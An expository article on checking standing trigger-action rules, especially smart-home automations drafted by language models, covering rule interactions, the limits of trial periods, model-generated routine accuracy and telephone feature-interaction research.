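# Verifying AI-Written Standing Rules That Run Long After Approval

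## Trigger-action rules and the gap between approval and failure

A trigger-action rule is a short program of the form IF an event occurs WHILE a condition holds THEN perform an action. People use such rules to control locks, lights, heating and cameras, and to connect online services, without learning a programming language. Once a person writes or approves a rule, it becomes a standing rule, which a machine carries out without asking again, often for months or years. Language models can now draft one from a spoken request, which leaves the person with little to do except approve it. But a rule that looks right when it is approved can fail months later because of a second rule, a rare event or a new device.

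McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, name three platforms for building these rules: IFTTT ("if this, then that"), an online service that links apps and devices; SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home system; and Home Assistant, free software that runs on a computer in the house. Google Home, the app that controls Google's speakers and thermostats, also has a rule editor.

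### Events and states

Home Assistant's *Understanding automations* introduces automations with a rule that turns on the living-room lights when a resident, Paulus, comes home after sunset. His arrival is the trigger, the darkness is the condition and switching on the lights is the action. Google calls the trigger a starter and uses the same names for the other two parts.

*AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) defines an event as something that happens in a moment ("it begins to rain") and a state as something that is true or false over a stretch of time ("it is raining"). A trigger is an event, and a condition is a state. Home Assistant's *Automation conditions* explains that the system checks the condition only when the trigger fires. If a rule turns on the lights when Paulus arrives after sunset, and he arrives at five but the sun sets at six, the lights stay off because the condition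 was false when he arrived and sunset doesn't trigger the rule.

McCall and colleagues describe a case with more at stake. A man called Bob has installed two rules: IF the time is 7 pm THEN lock the door, and IF Bob arrives home THEN unlock the door. One evening he comes home at 8 pm, and the second rule unlocks the door. It then stays unlocked for 23 hours, until 7 pm the next day, unless somebody locks it by hand. Bob believed the first rule would lock the door again behind him because he thought it applied all evening, but it triggers only at 7 pm.

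To fix this sort of mistake, Home Assistant's *Automation triggers* recommends adding a trigger for each relevant change and a condition for the situation. For Bob, that could mean IF the front door closes WHILE the time is between 7 pm and 7 am THEN lock the door. He would still need the old 7 pm rule for evenings when the door has been shut since the afternoon. Even with both rules, if somebody unlocks the door at 9 pm to wait for a visitor but never opens it, there is no closing event and the door stays unlocked until morning. A third rule could lock the door once it has been unlocked for ten minutes, but the three rules together only approximate the wish to "keep the door locked at night".

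A wish of that kind is a property, meaning a statement about the whole system that should always hold. Zhang and colleagues give the example that a window should never be open while it rains. The obvious rule, IF it begins to rain THEN close the window, does not guarantee this, because another rule or an unwitting person can open the window while it is still raining. It works better to have one rule that closes an open window when rain begins and another that closes the window if it opens during rain.

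Researchers have studied how people confuse events and states. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, found in two user studies that people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a given behaviour. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* reports an experiment in which 85 non-programmers tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. However, "when", like "if", may not help people tell the two apart.

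### Rules written on request

That ambiguity matters more once a model translates the request into a rule. Google Home's "Help me create" feature lets subscribers type or speak a request, which Google's Gemini model turns into starters, conditions and actions. One of Google's sample requests, "In the evening, lock all doors," could mean locking the doors once at dusk or keeping them locked until bedtime, which require different programs. Another sample asks for help to sleep better, which leaves even the choice of devices to the model.

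The user sees a short overview, can edit every part, and taps Save. The rule then stays active until someone switches it off. Google advises people to review each behaviour before saving, to avoid errors and conflicts. The app also flags certain faults automatically and will not activate a rule until they are fixed. Google lists a missing home address, a missing device, a missing permission and a value outside a device's range. These faults all concern the new rule alone, so the user has to compare it with the rules already running in the house.

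Samsung has a routine generator for SmartThings, and other 2026 products also make it quicker to set up a standing rule. In July, Google Home added ready-made automations that a user turns on with a tap (Mehrotra, 2026, *Google Home's latest update makes it easier for you to start using...*). Home Assistant has been more cautious. *Home Assistant Release Notes* (Releasebot, 2026) says the December release lets an outside AI assistant add software connections, organise rooms and devices, and "understand" existing automations, but users can limit the assistant to read-only access. In all these cases, a fixed rule runs later. A scheduled prompt, which a model interprets afresh at each run, raises further problems.

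### Three kinds of failure

Some rules are wrong as written, such as Bob's 7 pm rule if he wanted the door locked all night. Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting automations* describes a similar problem with rules about measurements. A trigger set to fire when a temperature rises above a threshold does nothing if the temperature was already above it when the owner switched the rule on. The rule fires only after the reading falls back and crosses the threshold again. A rule that should fire when a sensor goes from "off" to "on" can also fail if the device briefly loses its connection, because the system then records a change from "unavailable" to "on", which does not match. Careful reading or a good test can expose faults like these, since the rule and the platform's manual contain everything needed to find them.

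Other rules work correctly alone but cause problems when combined. A rule interaction occurs when one rule changes whether, when or how another acts. McCall and colleagues describe a home with the rules IF the user nears home THEN unlock the door, and IF the door is unlocked THEN turn off the security camera. The first rule's action triggers the second, so the camera turns off when the user nears home. Two rules can also send conflicting commands to the same device. If the same event causes one rule to lock the door and another to unlock it, whether the door ends up locked may depend on which command the system carries out last.

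An interaction between rules is a conflict only if somebody does not want the result. The resident who set up the camera may be glad that it stops filming when the family is in, but her husband, who is at work and counting on a record of who came to the door, may not be. Neither will find a mistake by reading each rule separately. Finding a conflict requires checking the whole set of rules together, preferably with a systematic search such as model checking, which explores every behaviour of a model of the home.

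Then there are rules that were right when the person approved them, until the world changed. Home Assistant's troubleshooting guide devotes a section to automations that used to work:

- The owner renames a device's entry in the system, and the rule keeps pointing to the old name.
- A lamp breaks, and its replacement gets a new internal identifier that the rule does not contain.
- An update removes an option on which the rule depends.
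- The system restarts while a rule is waiting out a delay, and the rest of the run is lost. Bob's proposed ten-minute timer would be exposed to the same accident.

Changes of this kind can affect many homes at once. In August 2026, a Home Assistant update created separate entries for some devices that two software connections had previously shared. In the forum thread on the release, *2026.8*, one user reported that more than 20 automations had failed, and another complained that core automations had broken without warning. A third participant replied that rules using devices would keep working and that the editor might only ask the owner to pick the device again, though he conceded that some older event triggers would need repair. It is unclear from the thread how widespread the damage was, but some owners learned only after the update that rules they had long stopped thinking about depended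 on an identifier they had never seen. Home Assistant did give notice of a November change to its naming system. In *Naming things in Home Assistant, shaped by your feedback*, Pragacz (2026) told users that their automations would keep working but that templates, the small formulas some rules contain, might need changing.

Changes outside the software can also make a rule fail. A rule that lowers the heating once the last phone has left the house works for two adults with a phone each. If a grandmother without a smartphone moves in, the rule will lower the heating while she is home alone, though nobody has changed the rule or any device. No check at approval could have ruled this out, because she had not moved in yet.

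### What a month's trial can reveal

A cautious owner might let a new rule run for a month and keep it if nothing goes wrong. This trial works well for catching faults that occur every day but poorly for catching rare ones.

Suppose that a rule fails only under one particular condition, and that this condition arises at random, once a year on average. If its rate is constant, the chance that it stays away for *t* days is e^(−*t*/365). A trial of 30 days therefore meets it with probability 1 − e^(−30/365), or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases the month passes quietly and the owner keeps a faulty rule. The same formula gives the chances for other frequencies and longer trials:

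| The condition arises, on average | 7-day trial | 30-day trial | 90-day trial | One-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once a week | 63% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| once a month | 21% | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| once a year | 2% | 8% | 22% | 63% |
| once in five years | 0.4% | 2% | 5% | 18% |

To have a 95% chance of meeting a once-a-year condition, the owner would have to run the trial for three years. A month without failures should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. If they initially saw a 20% chance that the rule hid a fault triggered only by that condition, they should still see a chance of about 19%.

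Ordinary events can produce conditions this rare. If a family comes home after dark without warning on one day in twenty, and a phone is flat on one day in twenty, the two will coincide about once in 400 days, provided they are independent. Conflicts between rules often require such a coincidence. A house may have many of these rare conditions. If it has twenty separate ones that each occur about once a year, a month's trial will probably reveal one or two, and the owner who fixes those may feel reassured while about eighteen remain.

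The calculation makes the trial look more effective than it is, for two reasons. It assumes a constant rate, but frost, heatwaves, holidays and clock changes happen at particular times of year, so a trial in June will not include the first frost. It also assumes that somebody notices the failure. Home Assistant records each run of a rule in a log entry called a trace, but a rule that never starts produces no trace, and an unlocked door at three in the morning looks just like a locked one. A trial of any length can test the rule against a change in the household or the software only if the change happens before the trial ends.

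### Approving an action and approving a rule

A person can judge the request "Lock the front door now" on the spot. She knows who is in the house and whether anyone is still in the garden. The bolt moves within a second or two of her approval, so almost all of what she knew is still true when the machine acts, and she can undo a mistake.

A rule separates those two moments. When she saves it, she agrees to the action every time the trigger fires and the condition holds, including on occasions that neither she nor the model has thought of. Even in a modest home, twenty devices that are each either on or off have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a rule that mentions only a clock and a lock applies in all of them. Nobody decided that the door should lock at seven when a child has just gone out without a key, but the rule will lock it because no condition excludes that case.

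A rule can also come to cover more devices after a user approves it. Home Assistant lets a rule address a whole floor or room instead of named devices, and since November 2026 it has allowed exceptions. A rule can switch on every light downstairs except those in the kitchen, and a lamp added to the kitchen next month will fall under the exception. This is convenient and usually what people want, but it means the user's approval extends to devices that nobody had bought when she gave it.

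The rule also affects people who did not approve it. Google restricts "Help me create" to adult administrators of a home and warns that the resulting automations may affect every device and every member of the household. An adult who asks for one action in a shared kitchen can see who else is there, but the rule will also run on evenings when she is out and affect people who never saw the overview she approved.

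## How language models write rules and what errors they make

To turn a request into a rule, a language model has to work out what the person wants and then write it in the format the platform accepts. Samsung's SmartThings stores each automation, which it calls a routine, as JSON, a text format for structured data. Even a simple routine needs several layers of nesting and a type label on each value, and models often get these wrong. *Description-Guided Intermediate Representations* (Jang, 2026) describes the generator that Samsung built to avoid these errors. It is part of the SmartThings Pet Care Assistant, which launched in September 2026.

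### From a request to a running routine

One request in Samsung's tests was to set an air conditioner to dry mode every day at 17:00. The generator gives a small, cheap language model the request and a list of the home's devices and what each can do. The model responds in a simplified format called an intermediate representation, which here contains little more than an operation ("set"), a capability (the air conditioner's mode), a value ("dry") and a time. A conventional program then looks up the air conditioner's specification, checks that the device supports the command and the value, and writes the full SmartThings routine.

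In the Pet Care Assistant, the requests come from a care plan that the assistant draws up for the devices in the home. If the generator rejects part of the plan, the assistant replans once, using the reason for the rejection. If that also fails, it drops the affected routine and keeps the rest. The user then selects "Start care", which registers the routines, and the ordinary SmartThings system runs them from then on without a model. Samsung chose this design to avoid the cost of an agent that watches the home all day. It also means a mistake the model made on the first day stays in the routine until somebody changes it.

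A much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, designed the simplified format. It first described a set of example routines in plain English, keeping the conditions, boundary values, units and delays but leaving out the platform's field names and nesting. It then designed the format from those descriptions and the matching requests. Jang reasons that a format designed from the JSON itself tends to keep the JSON's complexity. For the dry-mode request, for example, one format designed from the JSON required the value to be inside a labelled wrapper. The small model wrote plain "dry", and the translator stopped with an error.

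### How often the generator was right

The final test had 100 requests. The generator should have fulfilled 78 of them and refused the other 22, for example because the home lacked the device or the device lacked the function. Samsung compared the two kinds of simplified format with a model that writes the JSON directly. It built each version three times from scratch for each model setting, and these are the mean accuracies:

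| What the model writes | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, medium reasoning (reference) | Gemini 3.6 Flash, low reasoning | Gemini 3.6 Flash, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartThings JSON | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| A format designed from the JSON | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| A format designed from descriptions | 98% | 96% | 92% |

Most of the gain comes from using any simplified format. Designing the format from descriptions has a clear advantage only with the reference model, where the difference is three requests in a hundred. Using a stronger model did not eliminate errors either. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 97% when it wrote the routines itself, using formats and instructions it had refined on its own output.

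At 98% accuracy, a household that asks for twenty routines like those in the test has about a 33% chance of getting at least one wrong (1 − 0.98^20), if errors are independent. Real requests may also be harder than the test cases, which a model invented because privacy rules kept Samsung from using customers' requests. Some of the test cases may also resemble the cases used in development. Messier wording lowered accuracy in *FARM* (2026), which tests a system that picks the trigger and the action for an automation. The system got both right for 81% of clean requests and 62% of noisy ones.

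### What an exact match leaves out

Samsung scored the generator by exact match. A routine passes if its structure and values match those of an expected routine, with some allowances. For example, the routine can have any name, and a few cases list several acceptable answers. This strictly tests whether the model translated a request as the developers would have. The test depends on the developers' expected answers being right, and two cases from development show how hard it can be to get them right.

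In the first case, the user wants a light to turn off after ten minutes without movement, but only once per day. Both the request and the expected routine named a dehumidifier as the motion sensor. While analysing the failures, Claude proposed the living-room motion sensor instead, and the developers corrected both texts. Until then, a model that chose the real sensor instead of copying the mistake would have failed.

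The second request contained a threshold of "25 degrees" in a home set to display Fahrenheit. Claude proposed converting 25 to 77. The developers overruled it and chose to read a number without a unit in the unit the device specifies, and to convert only when the user names a different one. If the sensor reports in Celsius, this was clearly right, because no living room reaches 77 °C, so the rule would never have fired. But under this convention, someone who sees Fahrenheit in the app and asks for cooling above 78 degrees would get a threshold of 78 °C, unless the translator's range check rejects it. An exact-match test built on the convention would count that routine as correct.

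Each test case consists of a request, the device specifications and the expected answer. It omits the routines already running in the home, so even a perfect answer key would not account for them. A new routine that unlocks the door on arrival could match its expected answer exactly and still cause the camera to switch off, if an older routine turns off the camera whenever the door unlocks.

The comparison also never runs the routine, so it cannot expose problems that arise only in rare conditions. The corrected light routine, for example, can fail even though nothing in the request or the expected answer is wrong. If someone reads in the living room without moving for ten minutes, the routine turns off the light. If they switch it back on and later go to bed without turning it off, it stays on in the empty room all night because the routine runs only once a day.

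Refusals get a looser check. The generator passes if it refuses the right request and gives any reason, even a false one. A false reason could matter in the Pet Care Assistant, because the assistant uses the reason to replan.

Exact matching can also be too strict. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartIntent*, note that it penalises commands that are worded differently but do the same thing. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, had a related problem when they tested their smart-home agent, IoTGPT, against fixed answers. Given the request "If there's no one at home, save energy," IoTGPT turned off the appliances as expected but also locked the door, which counted as an excessive command. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored lower than some weaker models, which Yu and colleagues attribute to these two models adding more sensible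 extra commands. No fixed answer can suit every household, because whether locking the door is helpful depends on who has a key.

### Checks before the user approves

Samsung's translator rejects commands that a device doesn't support. In *SmartIntent*, a system for building automation, ordinary code similarly checks each command's format, device, action and parameters before it reaches a device. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a command can pass a format check and still mean the wrong thing.

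IoTGPT adds a trial run in a virtual copy of the home. It first breaks a request into smaller tasks, writes the commands for each, and fills in settings such as the temperature from the user's past preferences. If the trial's log shows an invalid command or a crash, the model gets the error message and revises the faulty part, usually with a limit of three to five rounds. The user can then read a short explanation and ask for changes. Yu and colleagues tested the agent without user review on 97 tasks, including 32 trigger-action rules. It produced all the required commands in up to 84% of tasks on a first pass, and the rate rose by up to 18% when it could reuse commands stored from earlier tasks.

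The trial run is good at finding commands that cannot work, such as one that sets the air conditioner to a mode it lacks. It would not find the problem with the reading light, because a light that turns off on command produces no error in the log.

An older design, Cheng, Xu and colleagues' *AutoIoT* (2024), compares the rules with one another. The user supplies photos of the devices, their manuals and any preferences, and a language model proposes a set of rules. The model then describes the rules in a short Python template, which a program converts into code for Maude, a language and tool for formal modelling. The template was added because the model made many syntax errors when it wrote Maude code directly. Maude searches the states that the home can reach for conflicts, such as two rules that turn the same lamp on and off, or a rule that triggers another. If it finds one, the model receives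 the details and rewrites the rules.

In a case study with ten devices, the model wrote ten rules and Maude found no conflicts, but some of the rules were odd. One turned on a pendant light when the room got too hot. Another turned off the desk lamp when the human body sensor detected nobody, but the sensor was in the bedroom and the lamp was in the living room. Anyone working at the desk would lose the light whenever the bedroom was empty. A search for conflicts between rules would not be expected to flag either one, since each rule is foolish on its own.

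Cheng and colleagues report how long each step takes but not how often the rules, or the formal descriptions of them, are correct. The accuracy of the descriptions matters a great deal because the same model writes both the rules and the description that Maude checks. If it makes the same mistake about a rule in both, the rules will pass Maude's search even though the description doesn't match the real home.

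### Time and changing surroundings

Models do much worse when the right answer depends on timing. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home in which temperature, humidity, light and air quality change gradually as devices run. Its clock can be sped up, so a test can check the effect of a scheduled action without waiting hours for it. The study gave 18 models 600 tasks, half of them impossible to fulfil. GPT-5.1, the best model overall, carried out 86% of the feasible direct commands, but succeeded in only 60% of tasks that set an action for a given time, 72% of those that tied an action to the end of a device's cycle, and 56% of those that required coordinating two devices. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, 46% and 34% on the same three kinds of task. It also tended to accept requests with contradictory times, and caught only 12% of the impossible requests that involved a set time, while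 GPT-5.1 caught them all.

Seo and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a lack of feedback. In over 40% of the successful direct-command tasks, the model had first made an invalid call, read the error message and tried again. The scheduling tool only confirms that it has registered the plan, because nobody can know yet whether the commands will work. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to review its schedules, both before and after they ran. It repaired at most 18.5% of its failures on tasks tied to a device's cycle and none on coordinated tasks. When it received a message that the scheduled commands had failed, it repaired between 55% and 67%. A home platform could only send that message after the failure, when the family may already have come back to a cold house.

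The tasks in *SimuHome* are single scheduled actions, and the tool accepts only a clock time. To turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes, a model has to read the remaining minutes and calculate the finish time. If somebody pauses the machine, the lights go off too early. A true trigger-action rule would wait for the dishwasher to finish.

*SMH-Bench* (2026) tests standing rules more directly and with newer models. It includes 150 tasks in which a model must create a rule with a time, a condition or both, such as starting the vacuum cleaner at 2 pm if the kitchen is above 35 °C. Given a full description of the home, the best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 71% of these tasks right, compared with 95% for simple commands. When it had to look up the devices itself, it got 64% right, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 65% to 49%.

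Accuracy fell in larger homes. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote 61% of the rules correctly in small flats but only 27% in a house with 135 devices. The user can notice some of these failures immediately. One model was supposed to write a rule that turned on the stair and corridor lights at half brightness when someone passed. It inspected the sensors several times and asked the user about those it could not find, but never created the rule. A rule with the wrong condition is more dangerous because it looks finished. In the tests where Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up devices itself, 18 of its 141 recorded errors were conditions that failed the check.

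Samsung's 98% may be higher than the 71% here because Samsung tuned its format, instructions and examples to one platform and fixed the faults that its own development cases exposed, while *SMH-Bench* tests general-purpose models in an unfamiliar home. Training can also close some of the gap. *HomeFlow* (2026) describes a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that practised in a simulated home where software could check the outcome. It reached 87% on a set of household tasks, ahead of leading commercial models. Models released since these tests probably do better, though higher scores on tasks of this kind would still be weak evidence of how a new rule interacts with existing ones.

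### Rules that fit one example too closely

A rule can also be correct but cover too little. The best evidence comes from email security, where companies keep many standing rules that flag suspicious messages. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) compared rules written by experts at their company, Sublime Security, with rules written by its AI system, ADÉ. They removed one expert rule at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base, gave ADÉ a single malicious email that the rule would have caught, and had it write a replacement. They then ran the original and the replacement on about 45,000 emails submitted over 14 days.

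Part of the comparison was a score for brittleness, meaning how easily an attacker could slip past a rule with a trivial change. A rule that looks for one exact web domain is brittle, since the attacker can register another. A rule that looks at behaviour, such as whether the sender has ever written to the company before, is more robust. The score adds up rewards *R* for robust patterns and penalties *P* for brittle ones, and converts their ratio to a scale from 0 to 100:

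*B* = 100 / (1 + e^(*k*(*R*/*P* − *x*₀)))

Here *x*₀ is the ratio at which the score is 50, and *k* sets how steeply the score falls as the ratio rises. Over the eleven rules with published results, the average scores for ADÉ and the experts were nearly equal, at 69.1 and 68.8.

Despite the tie, the experts' rules flagged malicious emails far more often than ADÉ's. Together, the experts' eleven rules flagged malicious emails 3,345 times and harmless ones 66 times. ADÉ's flagged malicious emails 740 times and harmless ones 16 times. Both sets were right about 98% of the time when they raised an alarm. For fake voicemail notifications, the experts' rule caught 304 malicious emails and ADÉ's caught six. ADÉ's rule still got the higher accuracy score, 0.92 against 0.83, because the formula rewards a rule for being right when it fires and for finding emails that no other rule finds, but does not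 count the malicious emails it misses.

Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that ADÉ worked at a disadvantage, because it was given one email while the experts drew on a large collection and years of experience. Even so, ADÉ's rules were not always narrower than the experts'. Its rule for emails impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase caught 116 malicious messages to the experts' 33, but it also raised 16 false alarms to their two. The brittleness score should be read with some caution, because it is based on the text of a rule and not on tests against altered attacks. ADÉ also gets feedback on robustness while it writes, so it could have adapted to this kind of measure.

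This narrowness probably occurs outside email too. *AIR* (2026) reports that some of the safety rules GPT-5 wrote for AI agents stuck too closely to the examples it had seen, while others were too abstract to apply to a concrete risk. Households also usually describe a single occasion when they ask for a rule, such as an evening when somebody left the heater on. A rule written only for that heater will pass every test on it but won't cover a heater in the next room.

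## Feature interaction in telephone networks

Rules that are individually correct and broad enough can still fail together if their authors worked separately. Telephone companies ran into this problem long before smart homes were common, and their engineers called it feature interaction. A feature is an optional addition to basic telephone service, such as call forwarding or three-way calling. Pamela Zave, who studied the problem for many years at AT&T, writes in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) that features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control the switches that connect calls.

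Many features work like standing rules. A customer subscribes once, and the switch applies the feature to every later call. Call forwarding when busy, for example, amounts to the rule "IF a call arrives WHILE the line is busy THEN send the call to another number."

Calder, Kolberg and colleagues explain in their 2002 review, *Feature interaction*, that companies typically added features one at a time, and different developers built and tested each one in isolation. Since all the features modified the same basic service, they often interfered with each other. Engineers have recognised the problem since the early 1980s, according to *About Feature Interaction*, an overview on Zave's website, and from 1992 industry and academia held regular workshops on it.

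Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, give a definition that can serve as a test. Two features *f* and *g* interact if *f* behaves differently when *g* is present than when *g* is absent, even if the difference harms no one.

At first, engineers looked for interactions by hand. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, describes comparing a new feature with the existing ones, one by one. Its example is automatic callback, which lets a caller who reaches a busy line have the call connected once the line is free. The caller cannot use it if the person at the other end has call waiting, unless another call is already waiting. As Au and Atlee explain, call waiting stops the switch from sending a busy signal, and automatic callback needs that signal to start. One customer's feature therefore disables another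 customer's by preventing an event it depends on.

### Call waiting and forwarding when busy

Suppose Maria subscribes to both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. She is talking to Tom when Lena calls. Call waiting should play a tone to Maria and keep Lena on the line until Maria answers. Call forwarding should send Lena's call to Maria's office. Both features respond to an incoming call when the line is busy, but the switch cannot both hold the call and forward it, so one of the features will not work as Maria expects. Neither feature has a bug, and each would pass a test on its own.

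Cisco's *System Description Release 4.4* (2007), the manual for a software-based telephone switch, describes one solution. Call waiting normally takes precedence, so Lena waits. If Ahmed also calls while she is waiting, the switch forwards his call to the office. The switch also forwards a call when call waiting cannot work, for instance because Maria is still dialling. This compromise is sensible, but it is a new behaviour that neither feature's own description contains. Someone who hates interruptions might prefer forwarding to take precedence, but the manual offers no way to choose this, because the manufacturer fixed the precedence of such pairs of features in the software.

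Some of the results are harder to guess. If a customer turns on both "do not disturb" and forwarding when busy, this switch forwards every incoming call, even when the line is free.

### Call screening defeated by forwarding

Call screening blocks calls from a line to certain numbers, and parents can use it to restrict what their children dial. Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, describes how a teenager can get round it:

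1. The teenager sets the family's line to forward its calls to a blocked number.
2. He picks up the phone and dials the family's own number.
3. Screening checks the number he dialled, which is not on the list, and lets the call through.
4. Forwarding then sends the call to the blocked number.

The obvious cure is to reverse the order, so that the switch works out the forwarding first and then screens the final destination. This stops the teenager, but it breaks something else. Suppose that a subscriber has used screening to block all long-distance calls from her line. She later visits a friend in a neighbouring town and forwards her calls there. When somebody rings her, the switch replaces her number with the friend's, finds that this is a long-distance number, and blocks the call. Neither order handles both situations:

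| Order of processing | Teenager forwards the line to a blocked number | Subscriber forwards her calls to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, then forwarding | Call connects, against the parents' wishes | Call connects, as she wants |
| Forwarding, then screening | Call fails, as the parents want | Call fails, against her wishes |

Bredereke traces the problem to the idea of a "called user". Before forwarding existed, the dialled number and the person who answered belonged together. Forwarding separated them, but screening still relied on the old meaning. He concludes that engineers must define the wider meaning explicitly and build every service that depends on that meaning on top of forwarding.

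Even then, they would have to decide what the wider meaning includes. The network could distinguish the two situations in the table by checking which line the call comes from, since the teenager calls from the family's own line and the subscriber's callers do not. But a teenager who rings home from a friend's phone would look like any other outside caller.

The same interaction can happen without anyone trying to cheat. In a version from Calder and colleagues, user A has blocked calls to user C, and user B forwards calls to C when busy. If A calls B while B is busy, A is connected to C. If the network prevents this, B's forwarding fails. Such cases are hard to detect because the two features belong to different people and may act at different stages of a call, in different parts of the network.

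Forwarding can also hide who is calling. In one of Zave's examples, Carol blocks calls from Alice, but Bob forwards his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, his forwarding feature replaces her number with his because he is considered responsible for that part of the call. The call then appears to come from Bob, so Carol's phone rings.

### How common interactions were

Nancy Griffeth worked at Bellcore, a research company that wrote technical requirements for American telephone networks. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) counted the specified interactions among eight common telephone features, including call waiting, three-way calling, forwarding when busy, caller ID and the emergency number 911. Of the 28 possible pairs of features, 20 had at least one specified interaction, and there were 37 interactions in total.

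Griffeth counted interactions that engineers had already identified and described, so her figure doesn't measure how many were harmful or how many remained undiscovered. It does show how much work a new feature could create. A set of *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for a hundred features. If the same share interacted, engineers would have about 3,500 pairs to resolve. The true share might be lower, because common features probably affect more of a call than obscure ones. But real systems were also larger. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, write that the industry had implemented thousands of features, too many for people to compare effectively.

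Checking every pair of features may not be enough. In Cisco's switch, anonymous call rejection takes precedence over unconditional forwarding, so a customer with both features does not have anonymous calls forwarded. Distinctive ringing, which marks calls from selected numbers, also takes precedence over forwarding. However, according to a footnote, forwarding comes first if a customer has all three features. Adding distinctive ringing to the other two could therefore cause anonymous calls to be forwarded. Testing two features at a time would not reveal this, and a hundred features make 161,700 groups of three.

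A feature can interact with another copy of itself. Zave describes a feature that waits until two phones are both free, calls its owner, and then calls the other person. Suppose Alice and Bob each activate it to reach the other. When both lines become free, the two copies start at about the same moment, so each finds a phone in use and gives up. They try again after the same short delay and fail again, although both phones are free between attempts.

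Pressing the hook briefly, known as a "flash", could mean four different things depending on the features in use, such as adding a person to a call or dropping one. Griffeth notes that the network usually resolved the ambiguity by switching off one of the features, and that customers had to learn arbitrary rules about which ones worked together. When someone in her home hung up too briefly after checking voice mail, the switch treated it as a flash and put the voice mail on hold. After the next call, the phone rang and played the voice-mail menu.

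Manufacturers continued to document these combinations long afterwards. Clearspan (2020), a supplier of business telephone systems, published a service interaction guide with a chapter for each feature.

### Three formal ways to find interactions

Researchers hoped software could take over the comparison before a feature went into service. Calder and colleagues divide the formal methods into three groups by what an engineer writes down about each feature.

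The engineer can write down properties only. A program then checks whether the properties of all the features can hold together. For Maria's line, let *b* mean that the line is busy, *c* that a new call arrives, *w* that the caller waits on this line, and *f* that the call goes to another number. With ∧ for "and", → for "implies" and ¬ for "not", the requirements are:

- Call waiting: (*b* ∧ *c*) → *w*
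- Forwarding when busy: (*b* ∧ *c*) → *f*
- The network: ¬(*w* ∧ *f*), because a call cannot go to both places

These three statements are consistent, because they are all true when nobody calls while Maria is talking. A contradiction appears only when the engineer adds *b* ∧ *c*, which means that somebody calls while she is talking. Then *w* and *f* must both be true, which the third statement rules out. This kind of check can therefore miss the problem if nobody includes the situation in which it occurs.

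Another approach describes only how features behave. It models each feature as a machine that moves between states when events occur. A program combines the machines and looks for general signs of trouble, such as a state with no way out, an endless loop, or an event with two possible outcomes. The program would flag Maria's line because the same incoming call can lead to either waiting or forwarding. Nobody has to state what the features are for, and Calder and colleagues suggest this may make the approach better at finding interactions that no one predicted.

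Au and Atlee tested a tool of this type on a published Bellcore collection of known interactions. They could describe 15 of the 19 features in their notation. The tool detected 11 of the 23 interactions, and they hoped it would eventually detect 15. One interaction it could detect is between three-way calling and call waiting, which both need a piece of equipment called a bridge. Each line has only one bridge, so the tool counts the bridges in use and reports when a call would need another.

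However, a search for general signs of trouble could easily miss the teenager's trick, because the call connects normally and nothing gets stuck. The call is wrong only because the parents wanted to block that number, so the engineer has to state the block as a property.

The remaining approach therefore uses both properties and behaviour. Suppose that feature *F*₁ on its own satisfies property *φ*₁, and feature *F*₂ satisfies *φ*₂. The check is whether the combination satisfies both:

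*F*₁ ⊕ *F*₂ ⊨ *φ*₁ ∧ *φ*₂

Here ⊕ stands for combining the features and ⊨ for "satisfies". If the answer is no, the features interact. Let *φ*₁ be "no call from this line reaches a blocked number". Screening satisfies this property on its own but not when combined with forwarding, so a search of the combined behaviour can find the teenager's call. However, the number of combined states grows very quickly. Of the ten studies that Calder and colleagues list under this approach, only one used full model checking, and many of the others examined selected or incomplete behaviours.

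All three approaches have trouble because features are supposed to change how the telephone service behaves. In ordinary logic, adding a statement never makes an old conclusion false, but adding a feature can. For example, "a caller who reaches a busy line hears the busy tone" is true of the basic service and false once the line has call waiting. A simple checker would report this intended change as a fault. One researcher, Hall, dealt with this by separating the behaviour that a feature introduces from the background behaviour that it inherits. Many apparent interactions turned out to be between one feature's new behaviour and another's background behaviour, and he could discard them as spurious.

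The checker cannot determine whether a change is allowed if a feature's description leaves out what the feature keeps unchanged, and it may raise false alarms if the description includes too many details of one implementation. Any result applies to the model, so it is useful only if the model matches the network customers use.

### Filtering and the evidence from industry

Fully analyzing every combination took too much work, so many researchers first filtered out combinations that were unlikely to interact and then studied the rest more closely. Calder and colleagues found that software engineers working on the problem preferred this filtering approach, and that many of them accepted that automated tools could only direct a thorough manual analysis. But nobody looks closely at the combinations that filtering removes. Comparing features in pairs, for instance, would give no reason to keep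 the three-feature case in Cisco's manual.

It is hard to tell how well any of these methods worked in practice. Calder and colleagues found five software-engineering papers with industrial-scale studies, while the papers that proposed complete development processes reported no experimental results. Calder and colleagues judged that there was "insufficient evidence published to draw strong conclusions". Most case studies of formal and online methods covered only a few experiments on interactions that the researchers already knew about, which is a poor test of a tool meant mainly to find unknown ones. One exception was Holzmann and Smith's use of a model checker on parts of a commercial product, Lucent's PathStar server. Tools entered in two public contests also found some unexpected interactions.

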